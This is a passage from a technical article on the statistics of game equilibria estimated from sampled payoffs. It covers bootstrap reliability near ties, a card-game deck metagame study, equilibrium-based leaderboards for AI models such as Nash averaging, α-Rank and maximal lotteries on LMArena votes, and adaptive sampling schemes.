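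Because of how ties count, the two sides' win rates add up to slightly less than 100%. In the equilibrium that Ramos and Soria computed for this raw matrix, the row player uses six decks. They also made a constant-sum version by averaging each deck's win rate with 100% minus its opponent's. That version has one symmetric equilibrium, which uses seven decks. Dragapult has no weight in either solution.

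Ramos and Soria then drew each win rate at random from its confidence interval and solved the game again, 10,000 times.

| Deck | Computed weight | Middle 95% of weights | Inclusion frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raging Bolt | 28.7% | 1.8–32.6% | 98.3% |
| Mega Absol | 13.0% | 0–32.9% | 97.3% |
| Grimmsnarl | 37.8% | 0–48.4% | 96.5% |
| Charizard Noctowl | 11.1% | 0–31.0% | 79.5% |
| Alakazam | 6.0% | 0–20.4% | 64.3% |
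| Gardevoir | 3.5% | 0–18.9% | 42.2% |
| Gholdengo | 0% | 0–34.5% | 40.5% |
| Dragapult Dusknoir | 0% | 0–12.2% | 22.1% |

The exact support returned in only 2.1% of the matrices. Ramos and Soria don't say whether they counted the six-deck or the seven-deck support, but the computed weights in the table match the six-deck solution.

Grimmsnarl has the largest weight in the computed solution, but its range starts at zero because it is missing from 3.5% of the resampled solutions and the range leaves out only the lowest 2.5%. Gholdengo has no weight in the computed solution but appears in two fifths of the resampled ones, sometimes with more than a third of the probability.

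Several decks are close to the border between used and unused, so any exact combination is unlikely. If the eight decks in the table entered or left independently, all eight would match the computed solution only about 9% of the time, and the other six decks would have to match as well. In the seven-deck equilibrium, the best unused deck, Gardevoir Jellicent, earns only 1.0 percentage point less than the used ones. The win rates are uncertain by 1.8 points either way in the matchup with the most data, and by about 9 points in matchups with around 100 games.

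Dragapult's case is clearer because it earns 4.0 points less than the decks in the mixture. This is an average over seven matchups, so errors in the individual win rates partly cancel. If each of the seven win rates had an independent margin of error of 5 points, Dragapult's average against this mixture would have a margin of about 2.4 points.

Ramos and Soria argue that Dragapult can't enter the support unless some win rate is off by more than half of Dragapult's shortfall, or about 2 points, and that this tolerance is well above the sampling error. But the tolerance is far below the sampling error of 9 points, and they seem to have confused 20 per thousand with 20 per cent. Their argument also keeps the opponent's mixture fixed, although errors in the other win rates can change it.

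A weaker limit does hold for the constant-sum version. Let v be the game's value, g the deck's shortfall against the old equilibrium mixture, and ε the largest error. In the changed game, an optimal strategy must earn at least v − ε against the old mixture. If it gives the deck weight x, then

x(v − g + ε) + (1 − x)(v + ε) ≥ v − ε,

so x is at most 2ε/g. An error of 1 point could therefore give Dragapult a weight of up to about half, as far as this argument can tell.

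The resampled solutions support the more modest conclusion that players used Dragapult too much. Its weight was zero in 77.9% of them and rarely above 12.2%, while its actual share among the 14 types was 22%. Its average win rate against those types has a confidence interval of 45.5–47.9%, and that result doesn't depend on solving the game.

The exact frequencies may be somewhat inaccurate if the program drew each matchup's two win rates separately. Both rates come from the same games, so separate draws lose the connection between them, which Wiedenbeck and colleagues preserve by resampling whole runs.

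### What a verified equilibrium leaves open

Ramos and Soria used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm with exact fractions that neither player in their equilibria can gain by switching to any of the 14 decks. This check is useful because a mistyped win rate can make it fail. Of the 14 bugs Lean caught during the project, 11 were miscopied percentages.

The proof shows that the regret is exactly zero in the estimated matrix Â, but the regret in the true matrix A can still be as high as 2τ. Lean can't check whether a deck's recorded win rate is close to its true one, or whether the tournament website's records are representative. It also can't check whether players want to win a single match, as the model assumes, or to qualify for the next stage of a tournament, which may favour more consistent decks.

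A Python script outside Lean produced the 10,000 repeated solutions. It also searched all 16,383 possible supports and found only one symmetric equilibrium.

### What an inclusion frequency means

Raging Bolt's 98.3% is an estimate of how often the solver would include the deck if someone collected a new dataset of the same size, not the probability that the true equilibrium uses it. *Bootstrap Approximation of Model Selection Probabilities for Multimodel Inference Frameworks* defines the bootstrap frequency of a statistical model in the same way, as an estimate of how often the selection procedure would choose that model in a new sample.

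The probability with which the true equilibrium plays a row can be very different from the share of samples in which the solver includes that row. If the true h in [[h, 0], [0, 1]] is 0.0001, the true equilibrium plays Row 1 almost always. But if the estimate of h has a standard error of 0.01, the solver leaves Row 1 out in almost half of all samples.

Biologists have argued over the same issue for decades. They build evolutionary trees from genetic data, then resample the data and report how often each branch reappears. According to *Weighted bootstrapping*, Efron and colleagues concluded that this percentage is a reasonable first approximation to a confidence level, but can be too high or too low depending on the alternatives near the true tree. *Phylogenetic Analyses* adds that whether the percentage is too high or too low also depends on how the reader interprets it.

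Assigning a probability to a claim about the true equilibrium requires a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each payoff value was before the data were collected. If the errors are normal and the prior treats all payoff values as equally plausible, this probability is close to the bootstrap frequency. But such a prior gives exact ties zero probability, which is a poor assumption for a pool that may contain copies of the same program.

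### Averaging the solutions

Outside zero-sum games, the average of the resampled solutions may not be an equilibrium. In the earlier coordination game, where both players receive 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, suppose the solver returns (A, A) for 70% of the resampled matrices and (B, B) for the rest. Averaging each player's strategy separately gives A a probability of 0.7. If both players use this mixture, each earns 0.58, but either could earn 0.7 by switching to always playing A. In either of the original equilibria, each player earns 1.

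Averaging the joint outcomes avoids this problem. Recommending (A, A) 70% of the time and (B, B) 30% of the time is a correlated equilibrium that gives each player 1, but it requires a mediator.

In a zero-sum game, averaging the resampled strategies reduces the guaranteed payoff only a little. If resampling changes no payoff by more than t, each resampled strategy guarantees at least the estimated value minus 2t in Â, and so does their average. The average can still describe the solutions poorly, as the average of 0.75 for Row 1 does in the section on near-ties.

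### When the bootstrap fails

When two programs are exactly tied, the bootstrap can still put one of them ahead in nearly every resampled matrix, because it resamples a single data set in which one program already leads by chance. In fresh samples, each would lead half the time. If program A's lead in the data set is d (negative if A trails) and the standard error of the difference is s, A leads in a share Φ(d/s) of the resampled matrices, where Φ is the normal probability used earlier for reversals. Across data sets, d/s is a standard normal variable, so this share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. One data set in ten will therefore show one of the programs ahead in more than 95% of the resampled matrices. More runs don't make this less frequent, because d and s shrink together.

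Hall and Miller (2009) prove in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* that if some of the ranked items are tied, or differ by only about a standard error, the bootstrap doesn't converge to the correct distribution of ranks as the sample grows. It tends to be overconfident, although it still correctly identifies which ranks are possible. By analogy, the list of strategies that appear in the resampled solutions is probably more reliable than their exact frequencies.

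They recommend drawing fewer observations than the original sample contains. With a tenth as many, the resampled averages are about three times as noisy, so a lead that arose by chance matters less. If two programs are tied, each would then usually lead in between 27% and 73% of the resampled matrices. However, real differences also look less certain. A lead of four standard errors would hold in only 90% of the resampled matrices, compared with more than 99.9% under the ordinary bootstrap.

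Hall and Miller used the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in a ranking of 75 secondary schools in New South Wales by exam results. With the ordinary bootstrap, the 95% intervals for a school's rank were more than 14 places wide on average. When they drew 35.5% as many results per resample as the ordinary bootstrap does, the intervals were 58% wider on average, and the widest covered 81% of the possible ranks.

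Fang and Santos (2014) show in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* that, when estimates have approximately normal errors, the ordinary bootstrap gives the correct distribution for a function of them if and only if the function is differentiable at the true values. The maximum of two averages has a kink where they are equal, so the bootstrap gives the wrong distribution if the true averages are equal.

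The value of a zero-sum game can have a kink too. For [[h, 0], [0, 1]], the value is h/(1 + h) when h is positive and 0 otherwise, with a kink at h = 0. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) describes almost the same case, an estimate that equals the sample average when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The bootstrap works when the true average is positive but fails when it is zero. *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* (2025) finds that it also fails when the true average is close to zero.

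Bootstrap confidence intervals can be badly wrong when strategies are tied. Suppose a player faces a fixed opponent and the analyst wants an interval for the payoff of the player's best strategy. If two strategies are exactly tied and their estimated payoffs have independent normal errors of equal size, the interval covering the middle 95% of the bootstrap results misses the true payoff in about 12% of data sets. With 14 tied strategies, it misses almost every time. Picking the highest estimate already overstates the payoff, and picking the highest again in each resampled matrix overstates it further.

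*Policy Optimization and Statistical Inference for Online Contextual Matrix Games* (Xiang, Wang and Cai, 2026) proposes bootstrap intervals for the value of a zero-sum game. The intervals rely on a result that assumes a unique equilibrium and a margin condition, which is meant to exclude games whose equilibrium support would change after a small payoff error. If Â contains a near-tie, an analyst can't be sure that A meets these conditions.

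The bootstrap bound on regret is less vulnerable. Suppose a player has two strategies, and the solver picks one that leads by d in the estimates but is really worse by h. If the errors are normal and the estimated difference has standard error s, the 95% bound on regret is 1.645s − d, or zero if that is negative. The bound fails only if d + h exceeds 1.645s. Since d + h is the error in the estimated difference, this happens only 5% of the time, however small h is. This may help explain why Wiedenbeck and colleagues found good coverage.

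When strategies in a zero-sum game may be tied, the linear programs described earlier give safer ranges for the equilibrium probabilities than the bootstrap does. These ranges are wider, but they hold for any true matrix within τ of Â.

### What to report

A report on an equilibrium computed from sampled payoffs should state:

- the number of runs behind each payoff, the standard errors, and which payoffs come from the same runs or from a fitted model
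- the solver, its tolerances, the selection rule and the weight of any regulariser
- an upper bound on regret in the true game, and whether it comes from a theorem or from the bootstrap
- each strategy's weight, with its range and inclusion frequency, including strategies whose computed weight is zero
- what the analyst resampled, how many times, and whether related payoffs stayed together
- the closest comparisons between used and unused strategies, with the standard error of each difference
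- sources of error that resampling can't show, such as a biased judge, an inaccurate simulator or missing strategies

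## Using equilibrium weights to rank AI models and agents

A leaderboard based on an equilibrium ranks models by their equilibrium weights, so an error that would barely lower a player's payoff can put the wrong model first. The mixture's low regret doesn't make the ranking more reliable, because the weights are used to compare models and nobody will play the mixture.

Some ranking methods order models by weight, the probability that the equilibrium mixture gives each one. Others order them by score, the expected payoff against that mixture. Every model with positive weight has the same score, so ranking by score ties them all for first place.

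### Nash averaging

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues proposed an early method of this kind, Nash averaging, in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). They wanted to replace Elo ratings, which give each player a single number and so can't represent cycles. In an example from the paper, one version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second beat a program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the first in 60%. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

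The analyst converts each win rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and solves the resulting antisymmetric matrix as a zero-sum game. If there are several equilibria, the analyst uses the one with the highest entropy. Each agent's score is its expected log-odds against the equilibrium mixture. In an evenly balanced cycle of three agents, each has a weight of one third. If an exact copy of one agent is added, the original and the copy each get a weight of one sixth, and every score stays at zero.

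Balduzzi and colleagues list continuity among the method's properties. They prove that if every entry of the log-odds matrix is within τ of its true value, the computed mixture has a regret of at most τ in the true game. (The general limit is 2τ, but here a mixture's payoff against itself is zero in both matrices, which removes one of the two errors.) The theorem limits the regret but not how far the weights can move. They call continuity "quite weak" and give an example in which the weights jump.

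In that example, agent 1 beats agent 2 by 1 + t in log-odds, agent 2 beats agent 3 by the same amount, and agent 3 beats agent 1 by 1 − 2t. When t is below 1/2, the weights are

(1 + t, 1 − 2t, 1 + t)/3.

When t is above 1/2, agent 1 beats both of the others and has all the weight, so agent 3's weight falls from almost half to zero as t crosses 1/2. The scores also jump. Agent 2's falls from 0 to about −1.5, which corresponds to an 18% chance of winning. No tie-breaking rule, including the highest-entropy rule, can prevent these jumps.

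Log-odds also magnify some sampling errors. An error of 0.01 in a win rate changes the log-odds by about 0.04 when the agents are evenly matched, but by about 0.21 when one wins 95% of the time. An agent that won every recorded game has infinite log-odds, so the analyst has to smooth the data first.

As with the copied program earlier, sampling error removes the equal division of weight between copies. An equilibrium mixture earns exactly zero against each agent in its support, so the part of the matrix for those agents is singular. An antisymmetric matrix with an even number of rows is almost never singular when the errors are independent and continuous, so the support almost always contains an odd number of agents. The cycle with a copy has four agents, and sampling error leaves three in the support. One copy gets about a third of the weight and the other gets nothing.

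Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published scores of 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. They used whichever equilibrium a linear-programming solver returned, rather than the one with the highest entropy. The human tied for first place, and they concluded that AI agents had not yet surpassed people on this benchmark. Every agent in the equilibrium's support ties for first, so the result depends on whether the human belongs in the support. Resampling the scores would have been a useful check.

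### α-Rank

α-Rank, which Shayegan Omidshafiei and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the equilibrium with a random process. It works for any number of players and doesn't require choosing among equilibria. The process moves between pure strategy profiles, and each step changes at most one player's strategy. If the switch would raise that player's payoff by d, its probability is

η (1 − exp(−αd)) / (1 − exp(−αmd)),

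or η/m if the two payoffs are equal. Here η is one divided by the number of possible switches, and m is the population size in the evolutionary model behind the method. The parameter α controls how strongly the process favours better strategies. A profile's ranking weight is the share of time that the process spends there in the long run.

As α grows without limit, this probability approaches η for every gain and zero for every loss, so the weights depend only on the sign of each payoff difference. In the zero-sum game [[h, 0], [0, 1]], any positive h makes the process cycle through all four profiles, and each gets a weight of 1/4. If h is negative, the process ends at Row 2 and Left, which gets all the weight. Changing h from 0.9 to 0.0001 therefore has no effect on the weights, but changing it from 0.0001 to −0.0001 moves all the weight to one profile.

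In 2019, Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, calculated how much data this version needs. Suppose payoffs lie between −M and M, there are S profiles and K players, and no two payoffs that the method compares are closer than Δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every comparison is correct if each profile has more than

8M² ln(2SK/δ) / Δ²

games. This is the Hoeffding formula from earlier with τ equal to half the smallest gap, since smaller errors can't reverse a comparison. For payoffs between −1 and 1, 100 profiles, two players and 95% confidence, the requirements are:

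| Smallest gap | Games per profile | Total games |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7,200 | 720,000 |
| 0.01 | 720,000 | 72 million |

An analyst rarely knows the smallest gap beforehand, and it shrinks as the table grows. Rowland and colleagues tested the method on a simulated football game with ten agents, which has 100 profiles and 900 comparisons. If 900 gaps were evenly spread between 0 and 1, the smallest would be about 0.001, and the formula would require about 72 million games per profile. However, some reversals are harmless because they affect only profiles that the process soon leaves.

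With a finite α, the weights change continuously with the payoffs. A switch that gains d is exp(α(m − 1)d) times as likely as the reverse switch. With m = 50 and α = 1, a gap of 0.01 makes the better direction only 1.6 times as likely, so an estimation error that reverses the direction has a limited effect. Rowland and colleagues also prove a sample bound for this case, but it is far too pessimistic to use. For a 2×2 game with payoffs between −1 and 1, α = 1, m = 2 and a permitted error of 0.1 in each weight, the bound requires about four quadrillion games per profile at 95% confidence. In their experiments on larger games, about a thousand games per profile gave reasonably accurate weights.

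### Turning payoff intervals into ranking intervals

Rowland and colleagues also show how to find the lowest and highest ranking weights compatible with a confidence interval for every payoff. If the intervals for two payoffs don't overlap, they determine the direction of the switch between them. Otherwise, the switch could go either way. A profile's weight is one divided by the average time the process takes to return to it, so choosing the uncertain directions to make this time as short as possible gives the highest weight, and making it as long as possible gives the lowest.

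The choices should also be consistent with a single payoff table, so a player can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A against the same opponents. Constraints like this generally make such problems very hard, but Rowland and colleagues prove that ignoring them here doesn't change the highest or lowest weight. Without them, the problem is a standard shortest-path problem with random moves, which a linear program can solve.

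In the game [[h, 0], [0, 1]], suppose the estimate of h is 0.01 and every payoff could be off by up to 0.02. We then can't tell which row is better against Left or which column is better against Row 1. The weights of (Row 1, Left) and (Row 2, Left) can each be anything from 0 to 1, and the other two weights can be anything from 0 to 1/4. Reporting the two intervals from 0 to 1 is much more informative than publishing a ranking that gives every profile a weight of 1/4.

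### Maximal lotteries for language models

A maximal lottery applies the same kind of equilibrium to votes. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed it as a voting rule in 1984. As in Ma and colleagues' vote matrices, each payoff is one model's margin of votes over another. The solution is a distribution over models, and no single model beats it on average.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how sensitive equilibrium weights are with an example of three models and two groups of users, English speakers and Spanish speakers. Both groups prefer Model 1 to Model 2 by 0.6 and Model 2 to Model 3 by 0.6. English speakers also prefer Model 1 to Model 3 by 0.6, but Spanish speakers prefer Model 3 to Model 1 by the same margin.

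If a is the English share of the population, Model 3's pooled margin over Model 1 is 0.6(1 − 2a). When a is below one half, the three models form a cycle, and each must earn exactly zero against the equilibrium mixture p. For Models 1 and 2 this gives

0.6p₂ − 0.6(1 − 2a)p₃ = 0,

−0.6p₁ + 0.6p₃ = 0.

So p₁ = p₃ and p₂ = (1 − 2a)p₃. Since the weights add up to 1, the solution is

(1, 1 − 2a, 1)/(3 − 2a).

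When a is above one half, Model 1 beats both of the others and the solution is (1, 0, 0).

| English share | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 25% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 49% | 49.5% | 1.0% | 49.5% |
| 51% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Between the last two lines, Model 3's share of the votes against Model 1 falls only from 50.6% to 49.4%. This difference barely affects regret. If the analyst publishes the 49% solution and the true share is 51%, the best reply to that solution wins just 50.6% of the votes.

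### Population shift and sampling error

The jump between 49% and 51% involves no sampling error. Each solution is correct for its own population, and collecting more votes wouldn't make them agree. An analyst first has to decide which population the ranking should describe.

Sampling error is a separate problem. Suppose the English share really is 49% and the analyst has 1,000 votes comparing Models 1 and 3 from randomly chosen users. The margin of 0.012 has a standard error of 0.032, so there is a 35% chance that the votes favour the wrong model. With 28,000 votes, the chance is about 2%. The standard error already includes chance variation in how many English speakers voted.

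The two problems are hard to tell apart in real data. Khalaf and colleagues analysed 37,109 votes on 23 models, collected from LMArena between April and July 2025, and grouped them by prompt language. English accounted for 71% of the votes, Polish for 13%, Russian for 10% and Chinese for 7%. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so each pair has about 147 votes on average, but only about ten in Chinese. With ten votes, the standard error of a win rate is about 16 percentage points.

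They report that two randomly drawn votes come from languages with opposite preferences 42–47% of the time for the five pairs of models with the most disagreement. This statistic reflects only which model leads in each language, not by how much, and it can't exceed 50% with two opposing sides. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4, English speakers favoured Opus in 54 comparisons, and the other three languages favoured Gemini in 5, 17 and 10 comparisons. If two models were equally good in every language, chance would put English on the opposite side from the other three about one time in eight. Language probably affects preferences, but these five pairs are weak evidence of it.

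### Robust lotteries

To protect a ranking against changes in the population, Khalaf and colleagues propose robust lotteries. The analyst specifies a set of plausible matrices instead of one. The robust lottery p has the best worst case over every matrix M in the set and every opponent j:

maxₚ min_M minⱼ Σᵢ pᵢMᵢⱼ.

In their main version, each group of users has its own matrix, and the groups' shares of the population are uncertain. A population is plausible if it can be reached from a reference population by moving up to a fraction ρ of the users between groups. Setting ρ to 0 gives the ordinary maximal lottery, while setting it to 1 allows any population, including one that consists of a single group.

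A linear program finds the solution. When ρ = 1, it maximises t subject to

Σᵢ pᵢMᵢⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≥ t

for every opponent j and every group k, where M⁽ᵏ⁾ is the group's matrix. With 23 models and four languages, that is 92 constraints. When ρ is smaller than every group's share, the worst shift takes ρ from the group where the lottery does best against j and gives it to the group where it does worst. The constraint for each opponent then becomes

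average margin − ρ × (best group's margin − worst group's margin) ≥ t.

The analyst can add other linear constraints, such as a limit on the average price of the models.

In the two-language example, full robustness gives (2/3, 1/3, 0) whatever the English share. This lottery wins at least 40% of the votes against any model in any population, whereas Model 1 alone would win only 20% against Model 3 among Spanish speakers. But a smaller ρ brings the jump back. With ρ = 0.05, the solutions are these:

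| Reference English share | Maximal lottery | Robust lottery | Robust lottery's worst win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.495, 0.010, 0.495 | 0.472, 0.007, 0.521 | 48.5% |
| 51% | 1, 0, 0 | 0.962, 0.038, 0 | 48.8% |

Khalaf and colleagues require the worst case of any fixed lottery to vary continuously with the set of matrices, and it does. But the lottery with the best worst case can still change abruptly, so their requirement has the same limitation as the continuity property of Nash averaging.

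The set of plausible matrices can also represent sampling error. Suppose it contains every antisymmetric matrix whose entries are within τ of the estimated margins. The worst case against opponent j then lowers the lottery's expected margin by τ(1 − pⱼ), where pⱼ is the lottery's weight on model j, because a model's margin against itself is always zero. The robust lottery can therefore be found by adding τ to each diagonal entry of the estimated matrix and solving for the row player. With two models whose estimated margin is h, the first model's weight is 1/2 + h/(2τ) as long as h is between −τ and τ. Ma and colleagues' squared-probability regulariser gives the same formula with its strength in place of τ, so the weight in the two-model case also changes continuously with h.

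With three models, the weights can jump even in this version. In the two-language example with τ = 0.1, Model 3's weight drops from 46% to zero when the English share rises from 50% to 51%. Robust optimisation protects the guaranteed win rate, but a leaderboard still needs a regulariser if its weights must be stable.

### The sample bound and the LMArena results

Khalaf and colleagues prove a bound for the case where the analyst estimates the groups' shares from n random votes. With K groups and probability at least 1 − δ, setting

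ρ = √(K/n) + √(2 ln(2/δ)/n)

makes the set include the true population and keeps the regret below 4ρ. For the LMArena data at 95% confidence, ρ is about 0.024 and the limit on regret is about 0.10, or five percentage points of win rate.

This result doesn't favour the robust lottery over the ordinary maximal lottery, because both have a regret of at most 2ρ on the same assumptions. The bound holds for the ordinary lottery because the groups' shares change by at most 2ρ in total, and no expected margin can change by more than that. The theorem also treats each group's matrix as exact, although most of the uncertainty in these data comes from the small number of votes per pair in the smaller languages.

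On the full LMArena data, the maximal lottery gave all its weight to Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the fully robust lottery divided it among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. Khalaf and colleagues also fitted lotteries to 80% of the votes and tested them on the rest, repeating this 200 times. Raising ρ improved the win rate in the worst-served language and slightly lowered it in the best-served ones. OpenAI's o3 was among the models that gained weight in these repetitions, although it received none in the full-data robust lottery. Which models receive weight therefore seems to depend on which votes are used.

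The gap between the win rates on the fitted and held-out votes fell from about 6 percentage points for the maximal lottery to about 2 for the fully robust one. Part of this improvement probably comes from spreading the weight over several models, which averages out their sampling errors. The robust lottery's win rate is therefore more predictable, but this doesn't mean its weights are more stable.

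### The cost when the pooled matrix is right

If the pooled population is what matters, a robust lottery loses some performance. In the two-language example, the fully robust lottery wins only 40% of the votes against Model 1 in every population, because Model 2 has a third of the weight and loses to Model 1 in both languages. The correct maximal lottery would win at least 50%. Using Model 1 alone has a worse guarantee than the robust lottery only when the English share is below one third. An analyst who is confident that the share lies between 45% and 55% would therefore lose too much performance by choosing full robustness.

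The weights also become harder to interpret, and reading them as a measure of quality would be misleading for both Model 2 and Model 3. Model 2 loses to Model 1 by 0.6 in both languages, but it gets a third of the robust weight because it beats Model 3, which would otherwise defeat the lottery among Spanish speakers. Model 3 gets no weight, even though Spanish speakers prefer it to Model 1.

Robust lotteries make the most sense when one choice has to serve groups whose future shares are unknown. A company that can see the language of each prompt could instead use a separate solution for each language, or contextual ratings like those of Ma and colleagues.

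### Recent ratings based on scores

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* rates a model by how much a player's payoff would change if they switched to that model at equilibrium. To limit the influence of near-copies, it uses a modified entropy that treats similar strategies as partly the same when selecting the equilibrium. The test started with 500 prompts and 17 models, then added up to 1,000 near-copies of prompts that were bad for one model, with random errors of up to 0.01 in the copies' payoffs. The equilibrium ranking changed only gradually, while the Elo ranking became increasingly distorted.

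That noise was much smaller than the sampling error in the data. Each payoff is the average of eight ratings from an AI judge, on a scale from −1 to 1. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average has a standard error of 0.18, about 30 times the standard deviation of the added noise. The test shows that the ranking resists near-copies, but it gives little evidence of how the ranking would change if the judge rated everything again.

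The same work found 128 mixed equilibria of one game, each with a regret of at most 0.01 and its own set of ratings. Its selection rule picks the equilibrium in which the players lose the least if they fail to coordinate. The rule makes the ratings reproducible, but the payoffs are too noisy to show that the other 127 equilibria are wrong.

*Deviation Ratings* rates strategies without having to choose among equilibria. It looks for the strictest coarse correlated equilibrium, meaning one that makes the largest gain from switching strategies as small as possible. That gain becomes the rating of the strategies that reach it. The method then fixes those ratings and repeats the procedure for the remaining strategies. The ratings are unique because they are the optimal values of linear programs, which stay the same even when several distributions achieve them.

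Unique ratings can still jump. The first optimal value changes by at most 2τ, but a small error can change which strategies reach it, and this affects every later step. In two-player zero-sum games, the ratings equal each model's score minus the value of the game. For the two-language example, they are:

| English share | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 51% | 0 | −0.6 | −0.012 |

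Here Model 2 falls from a tie for first place to a distant last, while Model 3's rating barely changes. In the maximal lottery, the same shift removed almost half the weight from Model 3 and only 1% from Model 2. Which model appears to collapse therefore depends on whether the models are compared by weights or by scores.

On LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, the method put four models, one each from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, in an exact tie for first place. The tie comes from the linear program and would appear even if every task score were exact, so it isn't evidence that the data can't separate the models. An analyst would have to resample the benchmark's questions and recompute the ratings to find out whether the same four models would still tie.

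## Deciding which payoffs to measure again

If an analyst ran every cell again, most of the runs would go to payoffs that can't change the solution. If two payoffs differ by d, it takes on the order of 1/d² runs of each to find out which is larger. A gap of 0.02 therefore takes a hundred times as many runs as a gap of 0.2.

Suppose one comparison in a 14×14 table of win rates has a gap of 0.02 and all the others have gaps of at least 0.2. With τ equal to half the gap, the earlier Hoeffding formula gives about 44,800 games per entry for the close comparison and 450 for the rest. Playing 44,800 games for every entry takes 8.8 million games. Playing that many only for the two entries in the close comparison, and 450 for each of the others, takes about 177,000.

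The analyst doesn't know the gaps beforehand and has to discover them while sampling. For one player facing a fixed opponent, this is a well-understood problem. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, cite the standard result. To find a strategy within ε of the best with probability 1 − δ, the total number of samples must be about

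Σᵢ min(1/ε², 1/dᵢ²) ln(1/δ),

where dᵢ is how far strategy i falls short of the best one. Games are harder because the relevant comparisons depend on the opponent's mixture, which the analyst also has to estimate.

### Entries that can affect regret

As the weighted bounds showed, only errors in a used row or column can affect regret. In an n×m game where the players use s rows and s′ columns, the number of relevant entries is

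n·s′ + m·s − s·s′.

The last term is there because the first two both count the entries where a used row meets a used column. In a 21×21 game, which has 441 entries, the totals are:

| Strategies each player uses | Relevant entries | Share of the table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 9% |
| 2 | 80 | 18% |
| 12 | 360 | 82% |

The supports come from the estimated game, so new measurements can change them. Lanier and colleagues therefore have the analyst solve the game with predictions in the unmeasured cells, measure every relevant entry that is still missing, and solve again. The analyst repeats this until every relevant entry for the new solution has been measured, which takes at most n + m rounds. Errors in the remaining predictions then can't affect either player's regret.

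The analyst can estimate the supports before doing any more runs by resampling the partly predicted game and solving it. If the estimated supports would require measuring nearly every payoff in the table, measuring all of them is simpler and takes few extra runs.

Once the relevant entries are complete, extra runs should measure them again. In Lanier and colleagues' test games, prediction errors caused most of the regret at first, but sampling error later became the main cause. This change happened before 20% of the table was complete in the easiest game and at about 40% in the hardest.

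Entries outside the relevant set can still determine which equilibrium the solver finds. Suppose two players receive 1 each at (A, A), 10 each at (B, B), and nothing if they choose differently. If the analyst has not measured (B, B) and a model predicts −1 there, A appears dominant and the solver returns (A, A). Measuring the three entries relevant to that solution correctly confirms that neither player has any regret, but it doesn't reveal the better equilibrium at (B, B).

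Zero-sum games are safer in this respect, because any other equilibrium strategy must be a best reply to the opponent's computed mixture. If every unused strategy earns strictly less than the used ones against that mixture, any alternative equilibrium can use only the same strategies, and the relevant entries are already enough to determine whether one exists. When payoffs are sampled, the unused strategies must earn less by more than the error.

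### Sampling until every comparison is settled

Some results depend only on which payoffs are larger, such as dominance, pure equilibria and α-Rank with unlimited α. For these, Rowland and colleagues propose ResponseGraphUCB (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound"):

1. List every pair of outcomes that differ in one player's strategy.
2. Choose an outcome from an unsettled pair, simulate it once, and update its average and confidence interval.
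3. Remove a pair from the list when the two confidence intervals no longer overlap.
4. Stop when the list is empty.

With suitable intervals, all the comparisons are correct with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples needed grows roughly as one over the square of the smallest gap. Ordinary 95% intervals aren't suitable because the analyst checks them repeatedly. If two programs are exactly tied and the analyst checks after every game, such an interval will eventually show a difference that doesn't exist.

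The method also needs a sensible way to choose which outcome to sample next. One version picks a pair at random and samples it until it is settled. On the simulated football game with 900 comparisons, this version used most of its 100,000 games on a few near-ties and got many of the other comparisons wrong. Requiring more confidence made the results worse, because each near-tie then used even more games. Rowland and colleagues also describe a version that always samples the unsettled outcome with the fewest games so far, which spreads the games more evenly.

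### Sampling in rounds and discarding strategies

Progressive sampling with pruning suits an analyst who wants to find all the equilibria of a large game. In the version by Areyan Viqueira and colleagues, the analyst samples every entry equally and calculates an error limit τ for the whole table. The analyst then repeatedly deletes any strategy that another strategy beats by more than 2τ whatever the other players do. In the next round, the analyst doubles the number of samples and samples only the remaining strategies. An analyst who wants only pure equilibria can instead drop individual outcomes with an estimated regret above 2τ, which removes more entries.

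The final estimated game has the same guarantee as one from equal sampling: with probability at least 1 − δ, its 2τ-equilibria include every true equilibrium. In large games, pruning can achieve this with far fewer samples. For zero-sum games with payoffs between −10 and 10 and a target error of 0.125, the totals were:

| Strategies per player | Equal sampling | With pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 million | 0.9 million |
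| 10 | 2.5 million | 2.7 million |
| 20 | 11.7 million | 8.3 million |
| 30 | 28.4 million | 16.9 million |

The runs with pruning continued past the target to an error of 0.08 or 0.09, so the table understates their advantage. The smallest games had too few strategies to discard.

Pruning also fails when many payoffs are equal. In the game Grab the Dollar, two players choose when to reach for a prize, and the first to reach gets it. The payoffs depend only on who is first, so few strategies are clearly worse than another, and pruning saved nothing.

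### Sampling until the regret is low enough

An analyst who needs only one good solution can stop much earlier. Wiedenbeck and colleagues use their bootstrap interval for regret as a stopping rule. The analyst picks a candidate solution and the largest acceptable regret, ε, then repeats these steps:

1. Calculate the bootstrap interval for the candidate's regret.
2. Accept the candidate if the whole interval is below ε, and reject it if the whole interval is above ε.
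3. Otherwise, collect more samples of the entries that can affect its regret, and return to the first step.

The rule has no formal guarantee, partly because the bootstrap assumes a fixed sample size and this rule checks the data repeatedly. In tests on 1,000 candidates per setting, it classified between 92% and 99.5% correctly. But it often needed more data than were available. In one set of tests on the credit network game, 710 of the 1,000 candidates were still undecided after all 2,644 recorded runs, so their classifications were guesses.

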